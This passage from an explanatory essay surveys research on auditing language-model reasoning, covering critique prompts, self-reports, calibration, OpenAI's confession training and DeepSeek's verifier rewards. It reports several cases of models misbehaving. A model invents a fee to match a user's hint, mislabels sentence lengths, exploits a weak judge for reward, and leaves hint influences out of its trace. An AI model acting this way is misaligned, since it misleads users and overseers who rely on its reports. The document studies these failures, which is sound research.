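Chang and Geng also compared polite and stern critiques. In the maths test, polite critiques repaired 49 wrong answers and stern ones 46, but polite critiques damaged 88 right answers and stern ones 32. The researchers conclude that a firm auditor helps a model resist a misleading user.

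However, the printed examples differ in more than tone. In one, Claude had correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor praised the calculation, then asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant that Claude had missed a setup fee. Claude invented a fee and changed its answer to $11,403. In all five printed cases where a model gives in to the hint after a polite critique, the auditor mentions the hint or its value again. In the stern critiques of arithmetic, the auditor instead points out a contradiction in the trace. The difference in damage could therefore come from what the auditor said rather than its tone.

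For the causal questions, Chang and Geng say they changed only the tone of the critiques, not the content. The stern critiques repaired 188 answers and damaged 149, a net gain of 39, while the polite ones repaired 154 and damaged 100, a net gain of 54. GPT-3.5 did worst, because the stern tone raised its damage rate by 14.8 points without raising its repair rate. Chang and Geng suggest that firmness helps in maths, where answers are definite, and does harm in more ambiguous subjects. The repeated hints could explain the difference just as well.

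In another test, two judges marked the same responses to the causal questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 30 more answers than it damaged according to GPT-4o, but damaged 11 more than it repaired according to the stronger GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5 and Gemini also went from a net gain to a net loss, and only Llama had a net gain under both judges.

Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge hid the models' tendency to give in to criticism. GPT-5.2 may well be the better judge, but without independent human marking, the comparison can't show which verdicts were right. It does show that a reported benefit can depend entirely on the choice of judge, because both judges marked the same responses.

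### Traces that are coherent but wrong

Chang and Geng prove that discussion among several agents ends quickly, but the proof assumes that the agents converge. If Dₜ is their disagreement after round t, the assumption is that each round reduces the expected disagreement to at most κ times its previous value, where κ is below 1. It follows that

E[Dₜ] ≤ κᵗD₀

With κ at about 0.7, the observed value, disagreement falls to a tenth of its original level within seven rounds. But as with self-consistency, agents that share a mistake can quickly agree on a wrong answer. The maths and causal tests used only one agent at a time, so the proof has little bearing on their results.

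All five models failed 51 of the causal questions, even after critique. Chang and Geng describe the traces as well-structured arguments for wrong conclusions, and see them as a limit on any audit that checks only the reasoning process. Fewer than 51 cases fit that description, because in eight the models gave a verdict with little or no reasoning, and the paper lists at least two others as having the correct verdict but failing to name the confounder. In some of the remaining cases, a model used historical trends to support a claim about what a policy would cause.

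The price problem can produce a trace like this too. Suppose the model writes that 25 per cent of 80 is 20, so the price rises by 20 to 100 and then falls by 20 to 80. The arithmetic is correct, and the conclusion follows from the steps. An auditor that only checks whether the trace is consistent will pass it. To find the mistake, the auditor has to compare the trace with the question, where the second percentage applies to the new price.

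Sometimes the question doesn't contain the information needed to reject a false premise. If a model wrongly believes that a drug is safe during pregnancy, its advice can be consistent with everything the patient has said. The auditor then needs to know that the drug is unsafe or look it up. Asking for a more detailed trace won't help if the added steps rest on the same belief.

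## How far a model's report about its own reasoning can be trusted

A model may report that a customer's note influenced it, that it is 90 per cent sure, or that it followed all its instructions. Rereading the trace may not show whether these reports are true, and each kind needs its own test.

| Self-report | What would make it true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| "The note influenced me" | The model would have been less likely to answer 80 without the note | Delete the note and ask again many times |
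| "I am 90 per cent sure" | The model is right about 90 per cent of the time when it states this figure | Mark many answers and compare |
| "I followed my instructions" | The answer, and the way the model reached it, met every instruction | Compare the instructions with the answer and any record of the model's actions |

### The human precedent

In one of the studies behind Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument about human self-reports, shoppers compared items of clothing laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost, but said they chose it for the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

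In another study, people saw lists of words that could affect their later answers, then guessed which words had done so. Outside observers who hadn't been through the experiment were asked to guess too. The two groups' guesses closely matched each other but not the words' real effects, which suggests that both groups were relying on the same general beliefs. Because both did badly, the study provides little evidence about cases where people explain themselves correctly.

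Many experiments on models don't compare the model's reports with an outside observer's guesses. If a model correctly reported what influenced it on 70 per cent of questions, that would be much weaker evidence of self-knowledge if a stranger who had read the same questions could identify the influences equally often.

The objection doesn't apply to the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model could. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this shows some privileged access, meaning information an outsider doesn't have. But they point out that the model was specially trained for the task and could have succeeded by simulating its own response, without monitoring anything.

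Singh and colleagues also built a kind of outside observer for two earlier experiments in which a model had to predict labels that researchers had derived from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The observer was a simple classifier that was given the same task but saw only the words of the input, as the model represents them before any processing.

One experiment used prompts containing a false claim that contradicted what the model had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The label for each prompt was how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own labels with 48 and 42 per cent accuracy on the two versions of the task. A classifier given only pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57 and 50 per cent. Gemma may still have had some access to its activations, but its scores are not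 evidence that it did.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

Even a trace written before the answer can leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the result shows why, when a trace doesn't mention part of the prompt, an auditor can't treat the omission as evidence that that part had no effect.

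Planting an error in the trace, as Han and colleagues did, tests whether the text affects the answer. In the price problem, an evaluator could add the line "a quarter of 100 is 30" and see whether the model answers 70.

Saffarini, in *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, planted four types of error in the reasoning traces of eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 30 problems. Each model had to give the answer that followed from the corrupted reasoning and, separately, solve the problem from scratch. The overall faithfulness score was 56.1 per cent, with the newest leading models scoring 67 to 69 per cent and the smallest 35 to 42 per cent.

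These scores are only indirect evidence about ordinary traces. A model told to follow a planted error might fail to do so because it ignores the text, or because it corrects the mistake anyway. A model that does follow the error might still have written its original trace to justify an answer it had already reached.

Saffarini then asked the models whether the corrupted traces contained an error. They detected an error in only 4.1 per cent of trials with a hint and 1.5 per cent without. On these figures, a model's report that its trace is free of errors provides almost no evidence that it is.

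However, the result probably depends on the format of the traces. Apparent detection rose above 95 per cent when the traces used a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" layout, an increase that Saffarini attributes to simple text matching. The low rates are also hard to reconcile with Stav and colleagues' results, in which models fixed most of their wrong answers to satisfiability problems after being told to check every clause.

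### "Could this bias you?" and "did it?"

A small self-published study, *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), shows how much the wording of the question matters. Two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, estimated 30 quantities after reading a misleading figure. In one prompt, they read that some sources put Senegal's population at 54 million, about three times the real number. The models also had to list anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate, either before or after giving it.

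The models listed the misleading figure in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, whichever order they used. But the figure had moved the typical estimate by at least 15 per cent in only eight of the 60 combinations of model and question. The models still listed it almost every time in the other 52.

The models weren't necessarily wrong, because a misleading figure could bias an estimate even if it didn't bias this one. A reader can see that from the prompt alone. Whether the figure changed the answer is harder to judge, because the model has to compare its answer with the one it would have given without the figure. When asked in the study to list only what had actually changed the estimate, the models listed the figure in 8.9 per cent of cases before answering and 5 per cent after.

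The models reported an influence more often when their estimate had shifted towards the figure. They did so in 10 of the 24 trials where it had moved at least 15 per cent, and in 15 of the other 336. They still missed more than half of the shifts, and most of their reports of influence came from trials without a shift that large.

Even this modest result depends on the scoring. The judge counted a report only if it claimed that the figure had changed the estimate. When the judge also accepted statements that the figure might have had an effect, the connection disappeared or reversed. In seven of the eight combinations where the figure had a clear effect, the model's typical answer was the figure itself, so the model may have been using the figure as a source.

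Other reasons for caution are that the study covered one kind of bias and one company's models, and that its "peer reviewers" were AI agents. Its results also contradict the claim, still in its introduction, that the order of the question and the answer matters.

In the price problem, any model that has read the note should say yes when asked whether the note could bias it. Asking whether the note changed its answer is better, but a no is weak evidence that it didn't. Giving the problem to a fresh copy without the note, as in self-blinding, is more reliable because it avoids the self-report.

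### Reports on injected concepts

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model correctly reports an ordinary internal state, because they don't know what that state is. In concept injection, researchers create the state themselves, so they know what it is.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern associated with bread, for example, he recorded a model's activations when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The word "bread" isn't in the prompt, so the model can't find the answer there.

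With a concept injected at the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

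In another experiment, which is closer to an audit, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated prompt, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The model's report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and altering that state could produce a false report.

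In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives the best results for any layer, counting only coherent replies.

| Model | Injections detected (per cent) | Concepts correctly named (per cent) | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
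| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |

Qwen's two figures come from different layers, so no single setting produced both. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" about 75 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. The injection also makes a model more likely to mention the concept, which could explain many of the cases where it named the concept correctly.

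Further tests support this. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected about as many injections as before. But when the injection was in the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on separate circuits in different layers.

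Qwen gave no false alarms, but with only 30 trials its true rate could still be around 10 per cent. More importantly, an injection can make a model answer yes to other questions. At one setting that was good for detection, 29 per cent of Qwen's coherent replies said it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real detection question, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting, but it might at many other layers.

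Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. When they used only the prompt to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore think the models react to anything unusual. They also argue that even perfect detection wouldn't prove self-monitoring, since a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold.

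Small changes in the instructions can also have large effects. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 3.3 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while a similar document helped a smaller Qwen model.

These experiments make it harder to claim that everything a model reports about itself comes from reading the conversation. But they are little help in auditing the price problem. If the model reported something unusual, the customer still wouldn't know whether the note or a mistaken rule produced the answer. And if the model learned during training that equal percentages cancel, using that rule might not seem unusual.

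A negative report would be even less useful. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects 53.9 per cent of them with no false alarms. When it reports nothing, the chance that there was an injection is still

0.461 / (0.461 + 1) ≈ 32 per cent

### Stated confidence

A model's confidence is easier to test than its account of what influenced it, because an evaluator only needs to know the right answers. But the test requires many questions. If a model says it is 90 per cent sure of an answer and is wrong, that one mistake doesn't show that its confidence was badly calibrated, since a well-calibrated model would still be wrong on about one in ten such answers.

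The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences according to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 of them right, then gives 40 with 70 per cent confidence and gets 28 right. The model is 15 points overconfident in the first group and perfectly calibrated in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points.

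Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured how well stated confidence matched accuracy for four reasoning models from December 2024 to February 2025, using five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85 per cent confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on older, easier tests but poorly calibrated on harder ones, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts.

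One would expect this pattern from models that are highly confident about almost everything. A model whose stated confidence is always 90 per cent will look well calibrated on a test where it gets 90 per cent right, and badly calibrated on one where it gets 40 per cent right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration depended less on its accuracy than the other three models' did.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 80 per cent of questions right and always reports 80 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its reports can't help anyone choose which answers to audit.

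Mei and colleagues say in their summary that more reasoning makes models more overconfident, but their detailed results are more mixed. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy and improved calibration. On SimpleQA, it hardly raised accuracy and made calibration considerably worse, because the models became more confident in their wrong answers. Extra reasoning may help a model solve a science problem, but it can't supply a fact, such as a date, that the model never learned.

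They also tested whether a model could improve its confidence estimate by auditing its trace. A new session received the question, the trace and the answer, and gave a confidence figure without changing the answer. In one example, the model had given 1961, with 75 per cent confidence, as the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra. The correct year was 1969. The audit found that the date rested on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20 per cent.

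Neutrally asking the model to reconsider made average calibration slightly worse. Asking it to find flaws improved calibration, especially on SimpleQA, and hiding the first confidence figure made the model even more cautious in the second session. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 benefited overall, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

These gains may come from lower confidence in all answers, rather than from the models getting better at recognising their errors. If a model is overconfident, a prompt that lowers all its confidence figures will improve its calibration, even if it lowers them just as much for right answers as for wrong ones. A user who discards low-confidence answers would then lose right ones too. The most critical prompt did slightly worsen calibration on StrategyQA, one of the easier sets in this test.

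### Confidence inferred from choices

A model may state a confidence figure because such figures are common in its training data. Instead of asking for one, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) adapts methods that psychologists use with animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult task.

In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions separately, and the model learns how often the teammate is right. For each new question, the model can answer or pass it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. Ackerman had already tested the model on these questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

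A model could also succeed by delegating questions that look difficult to anyone. When Ackerman controlled statistically for such signs of difficulty, some relationship remained between the model's uncertainty and its choices. Across the 17 models he studied, the strongest correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that uncertainty accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in choices. The models also relied heavily on how difficult a question looked.

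The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is told that its previous answer was wrong, but isn't shown that answer, and has to choose a different one. In the price problem, a model that can predict it would have answered 80 should avoid 80. Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral version, in which the model was told only that its response had been lost.

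Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed, on both sets of questions, an ability that other strategies, such as choosing at random, couldn't explain. They weren't the best models in every other respect, and Ackerman concludes that predicting one's answer and judging one's confidence are separate skills. Newer models generally did better at both games. The tested models are all old now, so current ones may do better still.

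### Confessions

One approach is to train the model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model writes a confession in response to a system message. The confession is a separate report on whether the answer followed the instructions. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions, assesses whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

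During training, the model receives one reward based on the quality of its answer. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. If the model cheats and then admits it, it keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns another for the admission.

In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after the first sentence, which had 11 words, and added similar labels to the others. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to alternate the lengths but had failed.

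Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

OpenAI says that almost all the missed violations came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. This limits how well confessions can reveal reasoning errors. If the model treats equal percentages as cancelling and doesn't detect the error, it will report that it calculated the price as asked. A confession is more likely to help if the model was told to ignore suggested answers but knowingly copied the customer's 80.

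The method was tested in a small-scale proof of concept on one model. It doesn't prevent misconduct, so someone still has to read the confession and act on it.

### Can a rewarded report still be evidence?

A reward for confessing reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, which may not be the truth. If the judge can't detect a serious violation, the model could list only a few trivial faults and still get full marks.

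Reporting a violation honestly could be riskier for a model than omitting it. Suppose the judge has a 1 per cent chance of detecting a subtle violation that the model omits, but a 5 per cent chance of misreading an honest description and marking it as inaccurate. If the penalties are equal, training favours omitting the violation.

Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), defend the method by comparing it to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can report its own wrongdoing, provide the evidence, and receive a reward for doing so. OpenAI also argues that giving a true account with evidence is generally easier than inventing a false one that will convince the judge.

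One of its experiments supports this. OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was easy to fool to train a model on both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly every case where it hadn't complied.

The defence is most convincing where a judge can easily confirm a confession. If the model admits that a sentence has the wrong number of words, anyone can count them. The defence is much weaker for a claim such as "the note influenced me", because the conversation doesn't show what the model would have answered without the note. A judge that rewards plausible reports could teach the model to mention every note it sees, and its reports would then be no more informative than its answer to "could this bias you?".

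Even if a model was rewarded for its reports, they can still be useful if evaluators have tested them on cases where they know what the model did, including kinds of violation that were not in its training. OpenAI tested its model on tasks unlike those it had trained on. But evaluators can only measure how often a model confesses to violations it commits in their tests, so good results on minor violations may not carry over to a serious one they have never seen it commit.

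## Models trained to check themselves

Many current models recheck their work without an audit prompt. Given the price problem, such a model might write "the changes cancel", then "Wait, the cut applies to the new price", and reach 75 before the customer sees any answer. A separate audit then has to find errors that this checking missed.

### How checking gets into the trace

Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program rewards those whose final answer is right. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, this program replaces the human feedback used in earlier training. In a common version, each solution's reward r becomes a score relative to the group:

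score = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the price problem. Six answer 80 and get a reward of 0. In the other two, the model starts the same way but then rereads the question, corrects its mistake and answers 75, which gets a reward of 1. Each solution's score is its reward minus the average, 0.25, divided by the standard deviation, about 0.43. The two right solutions therefore score 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right solutions more likely, including "Wait" and the second look at the question. Checking becomes more common because it led to right answers, although nobody programmed the model to check.

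This reward doesn't distinguish useful checks from useless ones. A solution that reaches 75 immediately and then confirms it three times earns the same reward as one that stops there.

### Recovery from planted errors

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues tested whether models correct errors within a single response. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then planted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or changing an operation, and the original model continued from the altered text. In another version, the opening came from a different model. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems answered correctly:

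| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The reasoning models R1 and QwQ recovered best from errors in their own openings, but the larger ordinary models also recovered in over 40 per cent of cases. In one case, Llama continued from a line that gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times her normal pay, corrected this to the 1.2 given in the problem, and recalculated. Silver and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning strengthens an ability that ordinary models already have.

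QwQ did much worse when it continued another model's text. Its checking seems to depend on the style of the text before it, whereas R1 could start checking after either kind of opening.

All of these models are old now. The planted errors may have been easier to notice than the models' own, and Silver and colleagues couldn't confirm that every provider's software let a model continue the altered text as its own.

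### The same error from someone else

Whether an error appears in the model's own reply can make a large difference. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui put the same wrong solution either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and measured how often the model went on to give the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

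It averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that don't use extended reasoning. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Error in own reply | Error in user's message | Error in own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| School maths with planted errors | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths with errors from real model solutions | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

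The models could correct most of the planted errors, but often didn't when the errors were in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning. Its average correction rate was 4.5 per cent without extended reasoning, 79.3 per cent when "Wait" was added, and 89.4 per cent with extended reasoning.

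Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets of reasoning traces, it contains 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 of these traces reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

"Wait" could also lead a model to abandon a right answer, but every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't measure how often this happens.

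The blind spot is also a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. When Tsui showed three small models errors they had actually made, but presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case "Wait" would not help.

The two experiments differ in emphasis, but their results are compatible. Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 43 per cent of the errors planted in its own openings, and it had a blind spot of 69 per cent on Tsui's school maths test. In both cases, the model could correct itself but often didn't. The stopping point may matter too. Silver and colleagues interrupted a solution partway through, so the model had to keep working and could run into a contradiction. In Tsui's trivial questions, the reply already contains an answer, and the model can end there unless "Wait" makes it continue.

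### Most rechecks change nothing

Reasoning models have the opposite problem and often check work that is already right. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split the traces of four reasoning models into steps and had GPT-5 label the steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning. GPT-5 then separated "rethinks", where the model changes its approach, from "rechecks", where it verifies an earlier result, and judged whether each recheck had found an error.

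Often, about a third or more of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. These comments were most common on MATH500, which is easier than the competition problems in the study. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40 to 58 per cent of the comments were rechecks, and about 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

Long and colleagues then tried to stop the rechecks. A small classifier detected when a recheck was beginning, and the system inserted a statement into the trace that the result needed no further checking. In the selective version, the system first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of about 10,000 and intervened only if more than 80 per cent of those 30 had changed nothing.

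The table shows the average percentage accuracy over five maths tests. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's printed averages don't match those scores.

| Model | All rechecks allowed | All rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.5 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.8 | 82.7 | 84.9 |

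Suppressing every detected recheck shortened the traces by 11 to 13 per cent and lowered accuracy by one to two points, so the few rechecks that find errors do help. They may help more than this drop indicates, because the models sometimes resumed checking after the inserted sentence. Selective suppression shortened the traces by 8 to 9 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy on average. The differences in accuracy are small and have no confidence intervals, and two of the five tests have only 30 problems each.

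According to the paper's summary, savings reach 20.3 per cent with accuracy maintained. That figure comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH500, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Selective suppression saved at most 16.8 per cent.

### Rewarding the verdict

Training a model to solve problems better doesn't necessarily make it a better checker. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve maths problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right. Each batch for the judging task contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, because otherwise a model that usually answers correctly could earn most of the reward by approving everything.

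They then tested the models as judges of another model's solutions:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's judgement and worsened the middle one's. But it improved the largest model's judgement almost as much as training to judge did, so the claimed gap between the two skills may not hold for bigger models. Training to judge also improved problem-solving. Models trained this way solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and their solutions were 24 to 74 per cent shorter.

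*FABSVer* (2026), a related method, trains models to solve problems and check their solutions within the same response. The paper reports that models begin by "free-riding" and only later learn to verify.

### DeepSeekMath-V2, step by step

Rewarding correct final answers can't train a model to check proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. It also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's solution, which is to reward accurate criticism.

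DeepSeek first trained a verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its faults and gives a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier can still earn a reward by giving the right score for an invented reason. In the price problem, it could correctly score the solution 0 but report that 80 plus 20 isn't 100. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Training multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, R_meta, so an invented fault can reduce the reward to zero.

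The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that gave those ratings also supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to get high ratings without writing better analyses.

The next step was to train a generator to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, the generator could use outside criticism to improve a proof, but it tended to call its own flawed proofs correct when it wrote and assessed them in one response. If the verifier gives the proof a score of s and the generator gives it s′, the new reward for a response in the required format is

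R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

The table assumes that the meta-verifier gives an accurate assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that writes a wrong proof gets more reward for reporting that it is wrong than for claiming it is right, but much less than it would get for a correct proof. It therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

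This training is weak because it treats the verifier's score as correct. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, the generator earns the full reward for agreeing with that score and loses up to 0.24 for reporting the flaw. OpenAI's training for confessions also depends on what the judge can detect.

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. DeepSeek produced these by running many checks on each new proof and having the meta-verifier confirm any faults they found. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the checks that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no check found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

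### Results and successors

For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, or 4,096 checks before any revision. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. According to expert graders, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

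Shao and colleagues also let the model revise its proofs using only its own assessments, and the proofs improved over up to eight attempts. When the model chose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs were better than average. The trained verifier graded the proofs in both tests, so they are weaker evidence than the competition results. Because the competition entries used so much computation, their results can't show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

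*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) suggests that rewarding self-assessment isn't essential. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues largely copied DeepSeek's reward for one of their models but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. They still trained another model on hundreds of thousands of examples of checking, and used both models as verifiers. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold, and used 2.31 billion tokens.

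Its verifiers overestimated the total by about two points. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. An independent panel of models later made the same mistake, and Moshkov and colleagues think the models share a blind spot.

Shared blind spots limit what repeated checking can achieve. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that DeepSeek's approach seems to have influenced. Its criticisms went through a similar second check during training. The verifier accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all pass. If each check independently had a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw, all eight would miss it about 6 per cent of the time (0.7⁸). But if none of the checks can recognise the flaw, eight will do no better than one. Requiring eight passes also makes false alarms more common. If each check had a 2 per cent chance of a false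 alarm, about 15 per cent of correct proofs would fail. Even so, the verifier achieved an F1 of 82.1 per cent, clearly outperforming GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting.

### What training changes that a prompt doesn't

DeepSeek prompted its generator to assess its own proof both before and after the special training, but only the training made the assessments reliable. The prompt warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" This was true during training, when a false claim lowered the reward, but the same warning has no penalty behind it in a prompt for any other model.

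A prompt can make a model more critical without making it better at recognising errors. That may be why Li-Chen and colleagues' theory-based critiques helped on one test and did harm on another. Training on right and wrong answers penalises both missed errors and false alarms, so the model can't get the full reward just by becoming more critical.

### Do better models still need audits?

A general request to check the answer may well matter less for newer models. Reasoning models already correct many of their mistakes before answering, and most of their rechecks only confirm what they wrote, so another request may only add one more confirmation. Gemini Pro gained less in most of Stav and colleagues' reasoning tests, which fits this explanation, although the model also had fewer errors left to correct.

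Nearly all the evidence for trained checking comes from mathematics, where developers have answer keys or experts who can agree on a score. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, a forum post that reviews research on how models manage their own reasoning, describes less encouraging results elsewhere. In one study, 18 models tended to use a narrower range of approaches as problems became less structured, when a wider range would have helped, and they repeated checks they had already made. In another, models trained for reasoning were often worse than ordinary models at declining unanswerable questions, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning trace but then gave a confident answer.

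Tsui's experiment suggests that self-correction learned in some subjects can carry over to others. Over 98 per cent of the traces used to train Llama came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on maths tests. The experiment does not show that training on maths would teach a model to check legal or medical advice.

A separate audit can still help when it adds something missing from the model's own rechecks in the same trace, such as a fact from an outside source or an attempt by a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the customer's note.

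## The procedures compared at equal cost

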